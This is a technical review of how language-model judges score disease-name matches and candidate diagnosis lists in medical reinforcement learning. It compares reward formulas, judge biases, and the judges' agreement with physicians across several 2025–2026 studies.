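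Hospital diagnoses are full of abbreviations. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency department diagnoses, justifies using a language model as the judge with the example of "CAD" for coronary artery disease. A manual review of 100 cases found the same number of matching diagnoses as the judge in 94 of them. That is encouraging given how messy emergency records are, but the figure combines all names, so the judge could get abbreviations wrong much more often than full names without changing the total much.

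Judges can also be too literal about closely related terms. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to check medical statements against a source text. One statement concerned acute rhinosinusitis, while the source discussed the common cold and acute purulent rhinitis, a nasal infection with thick discharge. The judge marked the statement unsupported, but the experts marked it supported. The experts' reading makes sense for a question about whether antibiotics help, though the judge's stricter reading would be easier to defend if the task were to compare diagnoses.

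Eponyms, or disease names taken from people, cause a similar problem, and they can also change meaning between languages. In French, "maladie de Charcot" usually means amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, but English-speaking doctors generally use "Charcot" for a joint destroyed by nerve damage or for Charcot-Marie-Tooth, an inherited nerve disease.

No published test appears to measure how judges handle abbreviations or eponyms in disease names. The ORDO test puts all kinds of alternative names in a single synonym class. A targeted test would be easy to build. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) describes a program that replaces terms from medical vocabularies with random synonyms, then swaps a controlled share for different concepts, so the right answer is always known. The same procedure could produce separate sets of abbreviations, eponyms and translations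 for testing a diagnosis judge.

The evidence on translated disease names is also indirect. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compared judgments of the same answers to general-knowledge questions in English and 22 other languages. On average, GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8 percent of the time, compared with 93.4 percent for a judge called Jev and 85.7 percent for a Qwen model. Jev's agreement fell to 77.5 percent in Yoruba.

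Language-model judges may grade medical answers lower when the answer and the rubric are in different languages. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports exploratory checks on health questions asked in Spanish, with the answers graded against English rubrics. Answers in English often scored higher than answers in Spanish, and translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish answers. In *HealMed* (2026), a language model and medical experts scored the same answers on a five-point scale for agreement with a reference. The model's scores were lower than the experts' by 1.04 points in Japanese and 0.62 in Chinese, but by only 0.02 in Thai, so a general penalty for languages other than English is unlikely. Different experts rated each language, so some of the gap may come from how generously they scored.

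### Who wrote the answer, and at what length

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) tested equivalence judgments on medical answers in French. Five models each answered 100 open questions that had reference answers, and a physician specializing in the blood vessels of the brain marked each of the 500 answers as equivalent to the reference or not. Five language models judged the same answers using an English prompt, which defined equivalence as covering the essential expected information. The prompt allowed additional or missing details if the answer would still satisfy the question.

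The physician accepted 150 answers and rejected 350. The table below shows error rates calculated from the published precision and recall. The last two rows are for versions of Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, after further training.

| Judge | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 4% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 10% | 76.2% |
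| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% | 13% | 77.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 28% | 28% | 71.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2% | 75% | 47.0% |
| Phi after supervised training | 9% | 62% | 54.2% |
| Phi after supervised training and GRPO | 37% | 25% | 71.4% |

These judges were much less accurate than GPT-4o was on exam questions, where Chen and colleagues measured accuracy above 90 percent. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 70 percent, and the best of these judges scored 77.6 percent. Judges with similar accuracy can also behave very differently. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B scored within one percentage point of each other, but GPT-5.1 rejected about two thirds of the correct answers and Qwen less than half.

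Some of GPT-5.1's apparent strictness may be due to generous marking by the physician whose judgments served as the reference. One question asked how to perform indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the voice box. The expected answer was a mirror with a headlamp or a flexible scope through the nose, but the physician accepted an answer that involved placing an otoscope, which is used to look into ears. A second clinician marked ten of the answers and agreed with the physician on nine, but ten answers are too few to show how common such generosity was.

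Agreement with the physician also varied with the model that wrote the answer. Belmadani and colleagues connect part of this to length. Three of the answering models wrote between 1,600 and 1,900 characters on average. The other two, which the researchers had fine-tuned on medical data, averaged 121 and 296. Grouping the published results by length gives these acceptance rates:

| Judge | Correct, long | Correct, short | Wrong, long | Wrong, short |
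| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 32% | 32% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 32% | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59% | 48% | 18% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 80% | 52% | 39% | 15% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 93% | 95% | 49% |
| Phi after supervised training and GRPO | 75% | 34% | 41% | 5% |

Every judge accepted wrong answers more often when they came from the long-winded models, and all but GPT-5.1 also accepted correct answers from those models more often. Length itself may not be the cause, because the answers also differ in style and content, and a long wrong answer is more likely to contain part of the reference. But when a judge's error rates depend this much on which model wrote the answer, its accuracy in testing may not hold after the policy changes.

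Belmadani and colleagues also suspect that Qwen3-Next-80B favors answers from its own model family, because its F1 was highest on answers from a small Qwen model. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. The evidence is weak, since MedGemma-27B had the same F1 of 66.7 on those answers, and GPT-5.1 and Phi-3.5-mini also had their highest F1 on them. The small Qwen model's answers may just have been easier to grade.

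The fine-tuning experiment used only 100 clinician-graded answers, plus 42 negative examples made by swapping answers between questions and 42 positive ones made by paraphrasing references. The team trained Phi-3.5-mini on these examples, first by imitation and then with GRPO, which rewarded it for matching the known grade. Accuracy rose from 47.0 to 71.4 percent, a statistically significant improvement. When the team skipped the imitation stage and used GRPO alone, the judge still accepted 63 percent of wrong answers.

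Most of that gain came from rejecting more answers. The untrained model accepted 409 of the 500 answers and the final model accepted 183, close to the physician's 150. The improvements in F1 and in correlation with the physician were not statistically significant. Belmadani and colleagues conclude that the training also made the judge less sensitive to which model wrote the answer, but their breakdown does not clearly support this, since F1 across the five answering models ranged from 43 to 56 before training and from 44 to 62 afterward.

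Other studies of long medical answers also find that judges tend to rate longer answers higher, though the size of the association varies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and 3.00 places better on six-turn conversations. The analysis compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model wrote them. *MeditronFO* (2026) found only a weak correlation between relative length and preference (0.13 or 0.14, depending on the judge), but the two models it compared wrote answers of similar length, so the judges had smaller differences in length to respond to. Longer answers may deserve a higher grade when the task is to give complete advice.

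A diagnosis is usually a phrase of a few words, so none of this transfers directly. The relevant experiment would add qualifiers, hedges or a sentence of justification without changing the disease, then check whether the grade changes. No published test of diagnosis judges appears to have done this.

### Asking the same judge twice

A judge's output is partly random, like the policy's, so it can grade the same pair differently on another call. This is a small problem for disease names. When Zhan and colleagues ran their rebuilt MeDxAgent judge three times, it gave 93 of 100 pairs the same grade every time, and it graded between 87 and 90 pairs correctly in each run. The rebuilt RareArena judge's totals varied even less, from 78 to 80. Lushnei and colleagues repeated their experiment four times with two Gemini models and found almost no change in overall performance.

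Models that judge general tasks are sometimes less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86 percent consistency across repeated trials at a temperature of 1, a setting that leaves word choice fairly random. Different judges agreed only 76 percent of the time.

Consistent ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave the same rating three times for 97.3 percent of answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3 percent, but Llama's ratings agreed less with human ratings than Qwen's did. The rebuilt RareArena judge was also consistent but often broke its own rules. A majority vote over several calls removes random errors but cannot correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Switching models changes the scores far more than repeating calls to the same model. On the same ten pairs of sibling subtypes in the ORDO test, with the same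 prompt, GPT-4o gave no credit and Gemma averaged 0.765.

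## Labels with several conditions and answers with several candidates

Each of the 100 ORDO pairs compares one disease name with another, but the label from a case report may list two conditions on one line. A patient can have two diseases at once, or a disease plus a complication that doctors treat separately. The policy's answer may also name several diseases, either as a claim that the patient has all of them or as alternatives. The judge then has to count the conditions and match those in the answer to those in the label before grading them, and a formula has to combine the grades into one reward.

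### Splitting, matching and scoring

Zhan and colleagues prompt their judge to split the label and the prediction into separate conditions by clinical meaning instead of wording. Qualifiers, including complications, do not count as separate conditions unless they are independent diagnoses. The judge then pairs conditions in the prediction with conditions in the label and may use each condition only once. If the label is "type 1 diabetes" and the prediction is "diabetes mellitus and type 1 diabetes", only one of the two predicted names can match, and the other is left over as an extra condition.

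The judge returns the number of conditions on each side and a grade for every matched pair, and the training program does the arithmetic. Let m be the number of reference conditions, n the number of predicted conditions, and s the sum of the match weights (1 for FULL, 0.85 for CORE and 0.50 for PARTIAL). The score is:

u = s / (0.30n + 0.70m)

This is a version of the Tversky index, a measure of similarity. It can be written as s / (s + 0.30(n − s) + 0.70(m − s)), where n − s is the part of the prediction that the label doesn't support and m − s is the part of the label that the prediction missed. A missed condition is therefore penalized more than twice as much as an extra one.

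The diagnosis earns credit only if u reaches 0.85. The table shows some cases before any correction from the disease databases. Its last column shows whether the answer counts as correct under the different rule that Zhan and colleagues use for their published accuracy figures.

| Reference conditions (m) | Predicted conditions (n) | Matches | u | Credit | Accurate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
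| 1 | 1 | One FULL | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | One CORE | 0.85 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | One FULL | 0.77 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | One FULL | 0.59 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 2 | One FULL, one CORE | 0.93 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | One FULL | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | Two FULL | 0.87 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | One FULL, one CORE | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |

The weight of a CORE match equals the cut-off, so an answer with a missing qualifier has no margin. If the label contains one disease, any extra condition makes that answer fail. The cut-off also removes much of the difference between the two penalties, because with a one-condition label, an answer with an extra condition loses all credit, just as a wrong diagnosis does. A correct diagnosis with one extra condition could pass only if the weight on extra conditions fell from 0.30 to below 0.18.

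When a label lists more conditions, an answer can contain more errors and still pass. An answer that fully matches both conditions of a two-condition label can include one extra condition and pass. With five reference conditions, an answer can miss one and pass, because four full matches and no extras give 4/4.7, or just over 0.85. This follows from applying a fixed cut-off to a ratio, and there is no obvious clinical reason for it.

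Using u itself as the reward, without the cut-off, would give a half-right answer some credit, but GRPO could then reinforce that answer as strongly as a fully correct one. Suppose that eight of the nine answers to a case score 0 and the ninth names one of two reference conditions, for a score of 0.59. Its advantage would be +2.83. A fully correct answer among eight failures would get the same advantage, because multiplying all rewards in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. With the cut-off, all nine answers would get a reward of 0, so the policy would get no help in moving from no correct conditions to one. Neither option is clearly better, and the choice matters mainly for cases that the policy rarely gets fully right.

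Zhan and colleagues used a lower passing score when they sorted cases by difficulty before training. Larger models attempted the cases that a small one had failed five times, and an attempt could pass with an average score of 0.55 from three judges. If those scores used the same weights, an answer that named one of two conditions would score 0.59, which was enough to mark the case as solvable but would receive no reward in training.

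### Lupus with nephritis

Lupus is a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, and nephritis, an inflammation of the kidneys, is one of its common complications. Suppose the label is "lupus with nephritis" and the policy answers "lupus". The result depends on how many conditions the judge finds in the label:

| Answer | Label counts as one disease | Label counts as two diseases |
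| --- | --- | --- |
| Lupus with nephritis | 1.00, credit 1 | 1.00, credit 1 |
| Lupus | 0.85, credit 1 | 0.59, credit 0 |
| Nephritis | 0.50, credit 0 | 0.59, credit 0 |

If the judge treats nephritis as a qualifier, "lupus" is the right disease with a qualifier missing, which is a CORE match and receives a credit of 1. If it treats nephritis as a second disease, "lupus" is a FULL match for one condition but misses the other, so the credit is 0 even though FULL is a better match than CORE.

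The written rule favors counting one disease, because it lists complications as qualifiers. But it makes an exception for independent diagnoses, and lupus nephritis could reasonably count as one. Doctors usually confirm it with a kidney biopsy, sort it into six classes and treat it with stronger drugs than lupus that spares the kidneys. Two competent judges could therefore reach different counts without misreading the prompt.

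The judge also recounts the label's conditions for every answer it grades, and the prompt doesn't guarantee the same count each time. Two consultations in the same group could both end in "lupus", with one earning full credit and the other none, and GRPO would then reinforce one and discourage the other for no medical reason. Even if the policy correctly answers "lupus nephritis", the judge might count one condition in the answer but two in the label, in which case only one pair can match and the score is 0.59. Counting each label's conditions once before training and storing the number would keep the label's count consistent, but the answer's count could still vary.

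It is hard to say how often this happens in TrustMed-RL. Its cases come from RareArena, whose labels follow Orphanet's disease names (Orphanet is the rare-disease catalogue behind ORDO), so most labels probably name a single disease. But some rare diseases have names that read like lists. Thrombocytopenia-absent radius (TAR) syndrome, for example, is one inherited disorder named after a shortage of platelets and a missing forearm bone. A judge that treats the name as two conditions would reject the correct answer "TAR syndrome".

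The ORDO test and the comparison with physicians both assign a single grade to each pair, so neither settles the question. The manual review of EarlyDx comes closest, but it checked only the number of matching diagnoses, and a judge can get that number right and still miscount the unmatched conditions.

### Extra conditions in the reward and in the reported accuracy

The published accuracy figures use the same match grades as the reward but combine them differently. An answer counts as accurate if every reference condition has a FULL or CORE match, no matter how many other conditions the answer lists. If the label is "sarcoidosis" and the model answers "sarcoidosis and tuberculosis", that answer counts as accurate but would have earned no credit in training.

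The other published scores roughly indicate how common such answers are. Soft recall is s/m, the share of the label that the prediction covers, and soft precision is s/n, the share of the prediction that the label supports. They would be equal if every answer contained as many conditions as its label. The table gives averages over the 2,500 test cases, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Soft recall | Soft precision |
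| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| TrustMed-RL | 37.1 | 34.6 | 31.8 |
| TrustMed-RL before reinforcement learning | 24.7 | 22.9 | 19.0 |

Precision is below recall for all four models, so their answers tend to contain extra conditions. If the whole gap came from accurate answers that add one condition to a one-condition label, which makes precision half of recall in those answers, about 29 percent of GPT-5's accurate answers would include an extra condition, compared with 17 percent for TrustMed-RL and 6 percent for GPT-4o. These estimates are rough because the true shares could be lower if some answers add several conditions, or higher if others leave conditions out, which narrows the gap.

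On the same assumption, the share for TrustMed-RL was about 35 percent before reinforcement learning and then fell by half, as one would expect from a reward that gives nothing for a correct diagnosis with one extra condition. GPT-5 never trained on this reward, and the accuracy rule does not penalize its extra conditions. If the estimate is about right, scoring both models by the reward's rule would roughly halve GPT-5's 17-point lead over TrustMed-RL.

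There are reasons for both rules. Accuracy measures whether the model found the disease, and a doctor who reads "sarcoidosis and tuberculosis" at least knows to look for sarcoidosis. But a policy trained on the accuracy rule could raise its reward by naming more diseases. Because the rules differ, the published accuracy is not the quantity that training increased, and it counts some answers as correct that would have failed in training.

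### Overlap between sets of exact names

*MedTVT-R1* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) rewards multi-disease answers without using a judge. Its policy is a 1-billion-parameter model that reads an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and blood test results from the same hospital patient and names any diseases it finds from seven groups, including hypertension, pneumonia, diabetes and sepsis. Many of these patients have several of the diseases, so the answer is a set.

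A program extracts the disease names from the answer with a regular expression and compares them with the names in the label. The reward is the Jaccard index, which is the number of diseases in both sets divided by the number in either. Correct formatting is rewarded separately. The Jaccard index is a Tversky index with a weight of 1 on both extra and missed conditions. An answer scores 1/2 if it names the one correct disease plus an extra one, or if it names only one of two reference diseases. The reward has no cut-off so, as described above, GRPO reinforces a half-right answer in a group of failures as strongly as it would a fully correct one.

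The method depends on exact names. Suppose the label is "hypertension; pneumonia" and the policy answers "high blood pressure; pneumonia". The two sets share one name and contain three in total, so the reward is 1/3. If the policy had left out high blood pressure, it would have earned 1/2. The synonym earns less than the omission because the program counts it as both a missed disease and an extra one.

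Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by first teaching the policy a fixed vocabulary. They had GPT-4o write the answers for supervised training and instructed it to include every disease on the label "using the exact wording I provided". The policy has therefore been trained on thousands of answers in that wording before reinforcement learning starts. This works for a list of about 50 disease names but would be much harder for the thousands of names in RareArena.

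A fixed list does not guarantee good labels either. The published list gives the name "persistent atrial fibrillation" to the diagnosis code I48.91, which in the US coding system means atrial fibrillation of unspecified type. This code is the most common in its group, with 2,623 cases. Two diabetes codes also share the name "type 2 diabetes mellitus with unspecified complications". If the training labels use these names, the policy learns to call a patient's fibrillation persistent when the hospital record doesn't specify the type, even though the program compares answers with labels correctly.

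Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the average F1 score from 0.499 to 0.519 on 375 test cases. Precision and recall both rose, each by less than 0.02, so the gain did not come simply from naming more or fewer diseases. However, the improvement is small, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the Jaccard reward with another way of scoring sets.

### Rewarding a ranked list

So far, an answer with several diseases has meant that the patient has all of them. Doctors also write *candidate lists*, or differential diagnoses, which give alternatives, usually with only one correct. Such a list is sensible early in a case, when the findings fit several diseases. The Tversky score handles these lists badly because it counts a list of five alternatives that includes the right one as one correct diagnosis and four false claims.

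In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for candidate lists in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Their policy first reads the patient's history and a description of how the tissue looks under a microscope. It then lists up to ten possible diagnoses, most likely first, and requests further tests. Once it has the results, it gives a final diagnosis. They trained the 7-billion-parameter policy on 959 Chinese cases, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge.

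The judge looks for the first candidate that is the same as the reference diagnosis and reports its position i and the number of candidates k. The reward for the diagnosis is:

R = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−k/τ))

If no candidate matches, R is 0. The constant τ (tau) controls how quickly the reward falls from one position to the next. At a τ of 0.8, each position is worth 29 percent of the one before it, and at 1.5 it is worth 51 percent. These are the rewards for a list of five:

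| Position of the correct diagnosis | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Each column adds up to 1, so the formula divides a fixed amount of reward among the positions. A list containing only the correct diagnosis gets the full reward. Physicians can give second place much more credit than this formula does. The scale of Del Monte and colleagues gives it 0.75, while the formula gives second place in a list of three 0.21 or 0.29, depending on τ.

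Hua and colleagues prove that the formula gives a higher reward when the correct diagnosis comes earlier in a list of fixed length, or when the list is shorter and the diagnosis keeps its position. They also show that a higher τ increases the gain from shortening a list. With the correct diagnosis in first place, cutting the list from five candidates to four adds 0.003 to the reward at a τ of 0.8 and 0.018 at 1.5. They therefore use 0.8 for cases with only the initial findings, where a broad list is useful, and 1.5 for cases that include test results.

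Under the rank-sensitive formula, the list with the highest expected reward contains only the most likely diagnosis, whatever the value of τ. The expected reward is a weighted average of the candidates' chances of being right, so adding a less likely candidate lowers it. Suppose the policy's five best candidates have a 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent chance of being right. The expected reward is 0.40 for the first candidate alone, but for all five it is 0.33 at a τ of 0.8 and 0.27 at a τ of 1.5. With a hit-or-miss reward, which gives 1 for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list, the expected reward instead rises with each added candidate that could be right, from 0.40 for the first alone to 0.80 for all five.

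The trained policies did not go that far and still listed seven to nine candidates. They were instructed to list candidates, and the reward includes a bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that can tell them apart. The reward also gives little incentive to shorten long lists. With the correct diagnosis first and τ at 0.8, a list of ten candidates scores 0.713 and a list of five scores 0.715. GRPO can magnify this small difference when the answers in a group differ only in length, unless the divisor has a floor, as in TrustMed-RL.

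### What the reward did to the lists

Hua and colleagues trained the policy with four versions of the reward and tested each resulting policy on 386 cases in Chinese and English. Three larger language models graded the results. The first percentage in the table is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the initial list, and the second is the share in which the final diagnosis was correct.

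| Reward | Average list length | Correct diagnosis in list | Final diagnosis correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit or miss | 9.56 | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 8.66 | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 7.25 | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 with test results | 7.39 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

The hit-or-miss reward produced lists close to the limit of ten, as the expected rewards would predict. The changing τ produced lists about two candidates shorter, yet they contained the correct diagnosis slightly more often. Ranking matters during training even when the test doesn't score it, perhaps because a policy that has to order its candidates learns more about which ones fit the case.

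The improvement in final accuracy is harder to explain. Hua and colleagues attribute it to a policy that explores while information is sparse and commits once the evidence arrives. But using 1.5 throughout applies the same reward to the cases with test results, and it reached only 31.6 percent. Neither constant setting beat hit-or-miss by much more than a point, while combining the two added almost seven. One policy learns both stages, so better first lists could improve the final diagnosis, but using 0.8 throughout produced equally good first lists and a final accuracy of 32.5 percent. Some of the gain may be luck in a particular training run. The published 95 percent interval for the best version, 35.3 to 39.7 percent, covers variation between test cases but not between training runs.

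Hua and colleagues describe the hit-or-miss reward as the limit of their formula as τ approaches zero, but the two match only when the correct diagnosis is in first place. In that limit, a correct diagnosis in any other position gets no reward, whereas hit-or-miss gives the same reward for all ten positions. A very high τ gives every position the same reward of 1/k. No value of τ turns the formula into hit-or-miss for lists with more than one candidate, so the first row of the table uses a different kind of reward from the others.

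### Finding the right position

The judge's comparisons matter more with a ranked list, because confusing two similar candidates can change the position of the match. In one published example, a 65-year-old man with a history of liver cancer has a mass in the floor of his mouth, and the biopsy shows liver-like cells that produce bile. The reference label is "hepatocellular carcinoma", the most common cancer that starts in the liver. The trained policy listed nine candidates, with "hepatocellular carcinoma" first and "metastatic hepatocellular carcinoma" sixth.

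At a τ of 0.8, this list would earn 0.71. But the tumor in the man's mouth has spread from his liver, so a pathologist could equally have labeled it "metastatic hepatocellular carcinoma." With that label, a judge that ignores "metastatic" would still choose the first candidate, but one that requires it would choose the sixth, and the reward would drop to about 0.001. In TrustMed-RL, the same disagreement would only affect whether the answer is graded FULL or CORE, which earn equal credit.

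The prompt handles labels with several conditions by asking the judge to consider only the primary diagnosis. For "lupus with nephritis", the judge would presumably look for lupus and ignore the nephritis. This makes the reward more predictable, but the policy gets no reward for recognizing a second condition, even one that changes the treatment.

Counting the candidates adds to the judge's work. Hua and colleagues tried a judge with 7 billion parameters, which nearly halved the resources needed for judging but made severe counting errors and wrong judgments. They went back to the 32-billion-parameter model, which occupied four of their eight graphics processors. Miscounting the length of the list does little harm, since ten candidates earn almost the same reward as five, but reporting the matching candidate as second instead of first cuts the reward from 0.71 to 0.20. The policy already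 writes its candidates in a fixed, comma-separated format, so a short program could number them, and the judge would only have to choose the one that matches.

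## How far judges agree with physicians

Several teams have had physicians and a language-model judge grade the same answers, and agreement ranged from 42 to 100 percent. The comparisons used different kinds of cases, grading scales and statistics, and much of the range comes from these differences rather than from how good the judges are.

Zhan and colleagues had two physicians grade pairs of disease names on which judges disagreed, and Hua and colleagues had one expert grade pathology diagnoses. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained a model, DiagAgent, to order tests and name a disease, and asked physicians to check the judge that scored it. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used a jury of three language models to score diagnoses for patients at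 a public hospital in Johannesburg. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark answers to medical flashcards. The flashcards cover more than diagnosis, but this study has the best data on how much physicians disagree with each other.

| Answers graded | Physicians | Grades | Judge's agreement with them |
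| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random diagnoses | Three per answer, majority vote | Match or no match | 100% |
| Pathology diagnoses for 50 cases | One | Hit or miss | Kappa 0.72 for candidate lists, 0.65 for final diagnoses |
| 1,000 answers to 200 German flashcards | Ten, majority vote | Correct or incorrect | Kappa 0.33 to 0.69, depending on the judge |
| 300 inpatient diagnoses | Panels of two | 1 to 5 | Kappa 0.44 |
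| 139 disputed pairs of disease names | Two, plus two language models | Four grades | 42% to 55%, depending on the judge |

### Random answers and disputed ones

Qiu and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 answers, and three senior physicians independently decided whether each diagnosis matched the reference label. GPT-4o judged the same answers and agreed with the physicians' majority in all 100 cases. Individual physicians agreed with the majority in 92.7 percent of cases on average, even though their own votes counted toward it. One of the three dissented in 22 cases.

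A judge that makes no errors on 100 answers could still have a true error rate of up to about 4 percent. The upper limit on its false positive rate is higher, because only wrong answers can reveal false positives, and Qiu and colleagues do not say how many of the 100 were wrong. On its hospital test cases, DiagAgent was right 63 percent of the time when it had to choose the tests itself and 88 percent when it saw the recorded results. At those accuracies, 100 answers would include about 37 or 12 wrong ones, so the judge's false positive rate could be as high as 10 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second.

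Zhan and colleagues picked the 200 pairs on which their judges disagreed most. Two senior physicians and two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Baichuan-M3-Plus, graded them. A pair stayed in the test if a single grade had the support of at least two of the four raters, including at least one physician. This left 139 pairs. Where the physicians disagreed, the reference grade therefore depended on which physician's grade the models matched. The 61 discarded pairs were probably among the hardest.

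Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same grade as the reference on 55.4 percent of these pairs, GPT-5-mini on 51.1 percent and GPT-4o-mini on 42.4 percent. GPT-4.1-mini, which graded answers during training, matched the reference on 46.0 percent. Gemma-4-26B also matched it on 46.0 percent, although it had come closest to the target rewards in the ORDO test.

These figures are low partly because of how the pairs were chosen. If eight judges split evenly between two grades on every pair, at most half of them can be right each time, so their average agreement with a perfect reference can't exceed 50 percent. The test can help rank judges on hard pairs, but 46 percent is not an estimate of how often GPT-4.1-mini was right in training, where many answers would have been easier to grade.

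The Johannesburg cases were also partly selected for disagreement, but of a different kind. Of the 300 cases, 139 were a roughly random sample, and Bassett and colleagues chose the other 161 because language models disagreed with the diagnosis made on the ward. Those 161 can be hard to diagnose and still easy to grade. If the reference is heart failure and the model answered pneumonia, the two clearly don't match.

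### More grades, more ways to disagree

Raters using four grades can disagree about how good a match is, as well as whether there is one. Exact agreement treats a disagreement between FULL and CORE as just as serious as one between FULL and NULL. This is misleading for TrustMed-RL because FULL and CORE normally earn the same credit in training. Zhan and colleagues do not report how often the judge and the physicians fall on the same side of the cut-off, which would be a more useful figure.

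The judges' average errors suggest that many of their disagreements with physicians were serious. GPT-4.1-mini's rewards were off by an average of 0.334 across the 139 pairs. It agreed exactly on 46 percent of them, so its error on the rest averaged roughly 0.6. Two grades differ by more than 0.5 only when one is NULL and the other is CORE or FULL, so a fair number of the disagreements must have been about whether the answer deserved any credit.

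On the five-point scale in Johannesburg, the jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently stricter than the physicians, scoring about one point lower on average. Each panel of two specialists worked out its own diagnosis from the patient's records before scoring a diagnosis from one randomly chosen language model. The jury saw only the model's output and the panel's reference diagnosis. This may explain some of the gap, because a specialist who has read the records can recognize a different diagnosis as reasonable.

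A constant gap like this lowers weighted kappa, which measures agreement between the scores themselves, but not Spearman's correlation, which compares only their order. A jury that always scored one point lower than the panels could still have a Spearman correlation of 1. The jury's weighted kappa for diagnosis was 0.44, while its Spearman correlation with the panels was 0.68.

The gap's effect on training would depend on the reward. If the score itself were the reward, a constant difference would not affect GRPO. But if an answer needed a 4 to earn credit, correct answers that physicians scored 4 and the jury scored 3 would earn none.

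Bassett and colleagues removed the average gap by fitting the jury's scores to 330 scores from physicians. Because no score can rise above 5, this also narrowed the spread between the best and worst results from 29 to 13 percent. A finer scale also allows more noise. When the team had the jury models score three diagnoses 30 times each, some runs split evenly between 3 and 4.

### How far physicians agree with each other

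In the German study, ten physicians independently marked 1,000 answers that five language models had written to 200 flashcards. They used the reference answers and followed the same written guidelines. On average, two physicians agreed on 84 percent of the answers, and the mean kappa between pairs was 0.61.

Disagreement among physicians limits how well any judge can score. If two physicians make mistakes independently and agree on 84 percent of answers, each is right about 91 percent of the time. Even a perfect judge would then disagree with each of them on about 9 percent of answers. A majority vote is a better reference because it cancels many individual mistakes. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, average agreement rose to 88 percent and kappa to 0.71.

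The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.69 against the majority of all ten physicians, so it did about as well as a typical physician. The other eight judges scored between 0.33 and 0.62. The kappas of 0.72 and 0.65 that Hua and colleagues found against a single expert are respectable by this standard, and might have been higher against a panel.

In the sample of Qiu and colleagues, pairs of physicians agreed only about 85 percent of the time on whether two disease names match. This is almost the same as in Germany, although one might expect closer agreement on disease names than on whether a flashcard answer is correct. Of the 22 dissenting votes, 18 came from the rater listed first and none from the second. If each column of votes is one person, a single physician with a different standard caused most of the disagreement. That would fit the differences between published rubrics,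 since a physician who insists on the right subtype will reject answers that a colleague accepts.

Bassett and colleagues had a second panel of physicians score 30 of the model diagnoses. Like the jury, this panel saw the reference but not the patient's records. Its kappa with the original panels was 0.41, slightly below the jury's 0.44. Thirty cases are too few to show that the jury was better, but it did not appear to be much worse than physicians who had the same information.

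The original panels may also have been wrong on some cases. The team picked 20 cases on which the language models disagreed most with the panel and gave them to its most senior specialists, who could see both diagnoses. The team concluded that the models' combined diagnoses had outperformed the panels' on these cases. Because the cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, they don't show how often panels err. But wherever the panel was wrong, a judge that perfectly followed the panel's diagnosis would have rejected the right one.

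Physicians in the German study could abstain from grading an answer if they lacked the expertise. The median physician did so for 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini had the same option but never used it. The agreement figures leave out abstentions, so they exclude some of the answers that physicians found hardest to grade. The judges in TrustMed-RL and the pathology project cannot abstain, so they grade every diagnosis, however doubtful.

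### What kappa leaves out

Kappa depends on how many of the answers are correct as well as on how accurate the raters are. The German physicians agreed on 89 percent of the answers written by Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and on 83 percent of those by the larger Gemma 3 27B, but their kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66). Only about 14 percent of the small model's answers were correct, and two raters who each accepted 14 percent of answers at random would agree 76 percent of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so the same rate of disagreement lowers it more when chance agreement is high.

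The effect can be large. Take a judge that wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5 percent of wrong ones, and compare it with a perfect reference:

| Share of answers that are correct | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 25% | 95% | 0.87 |
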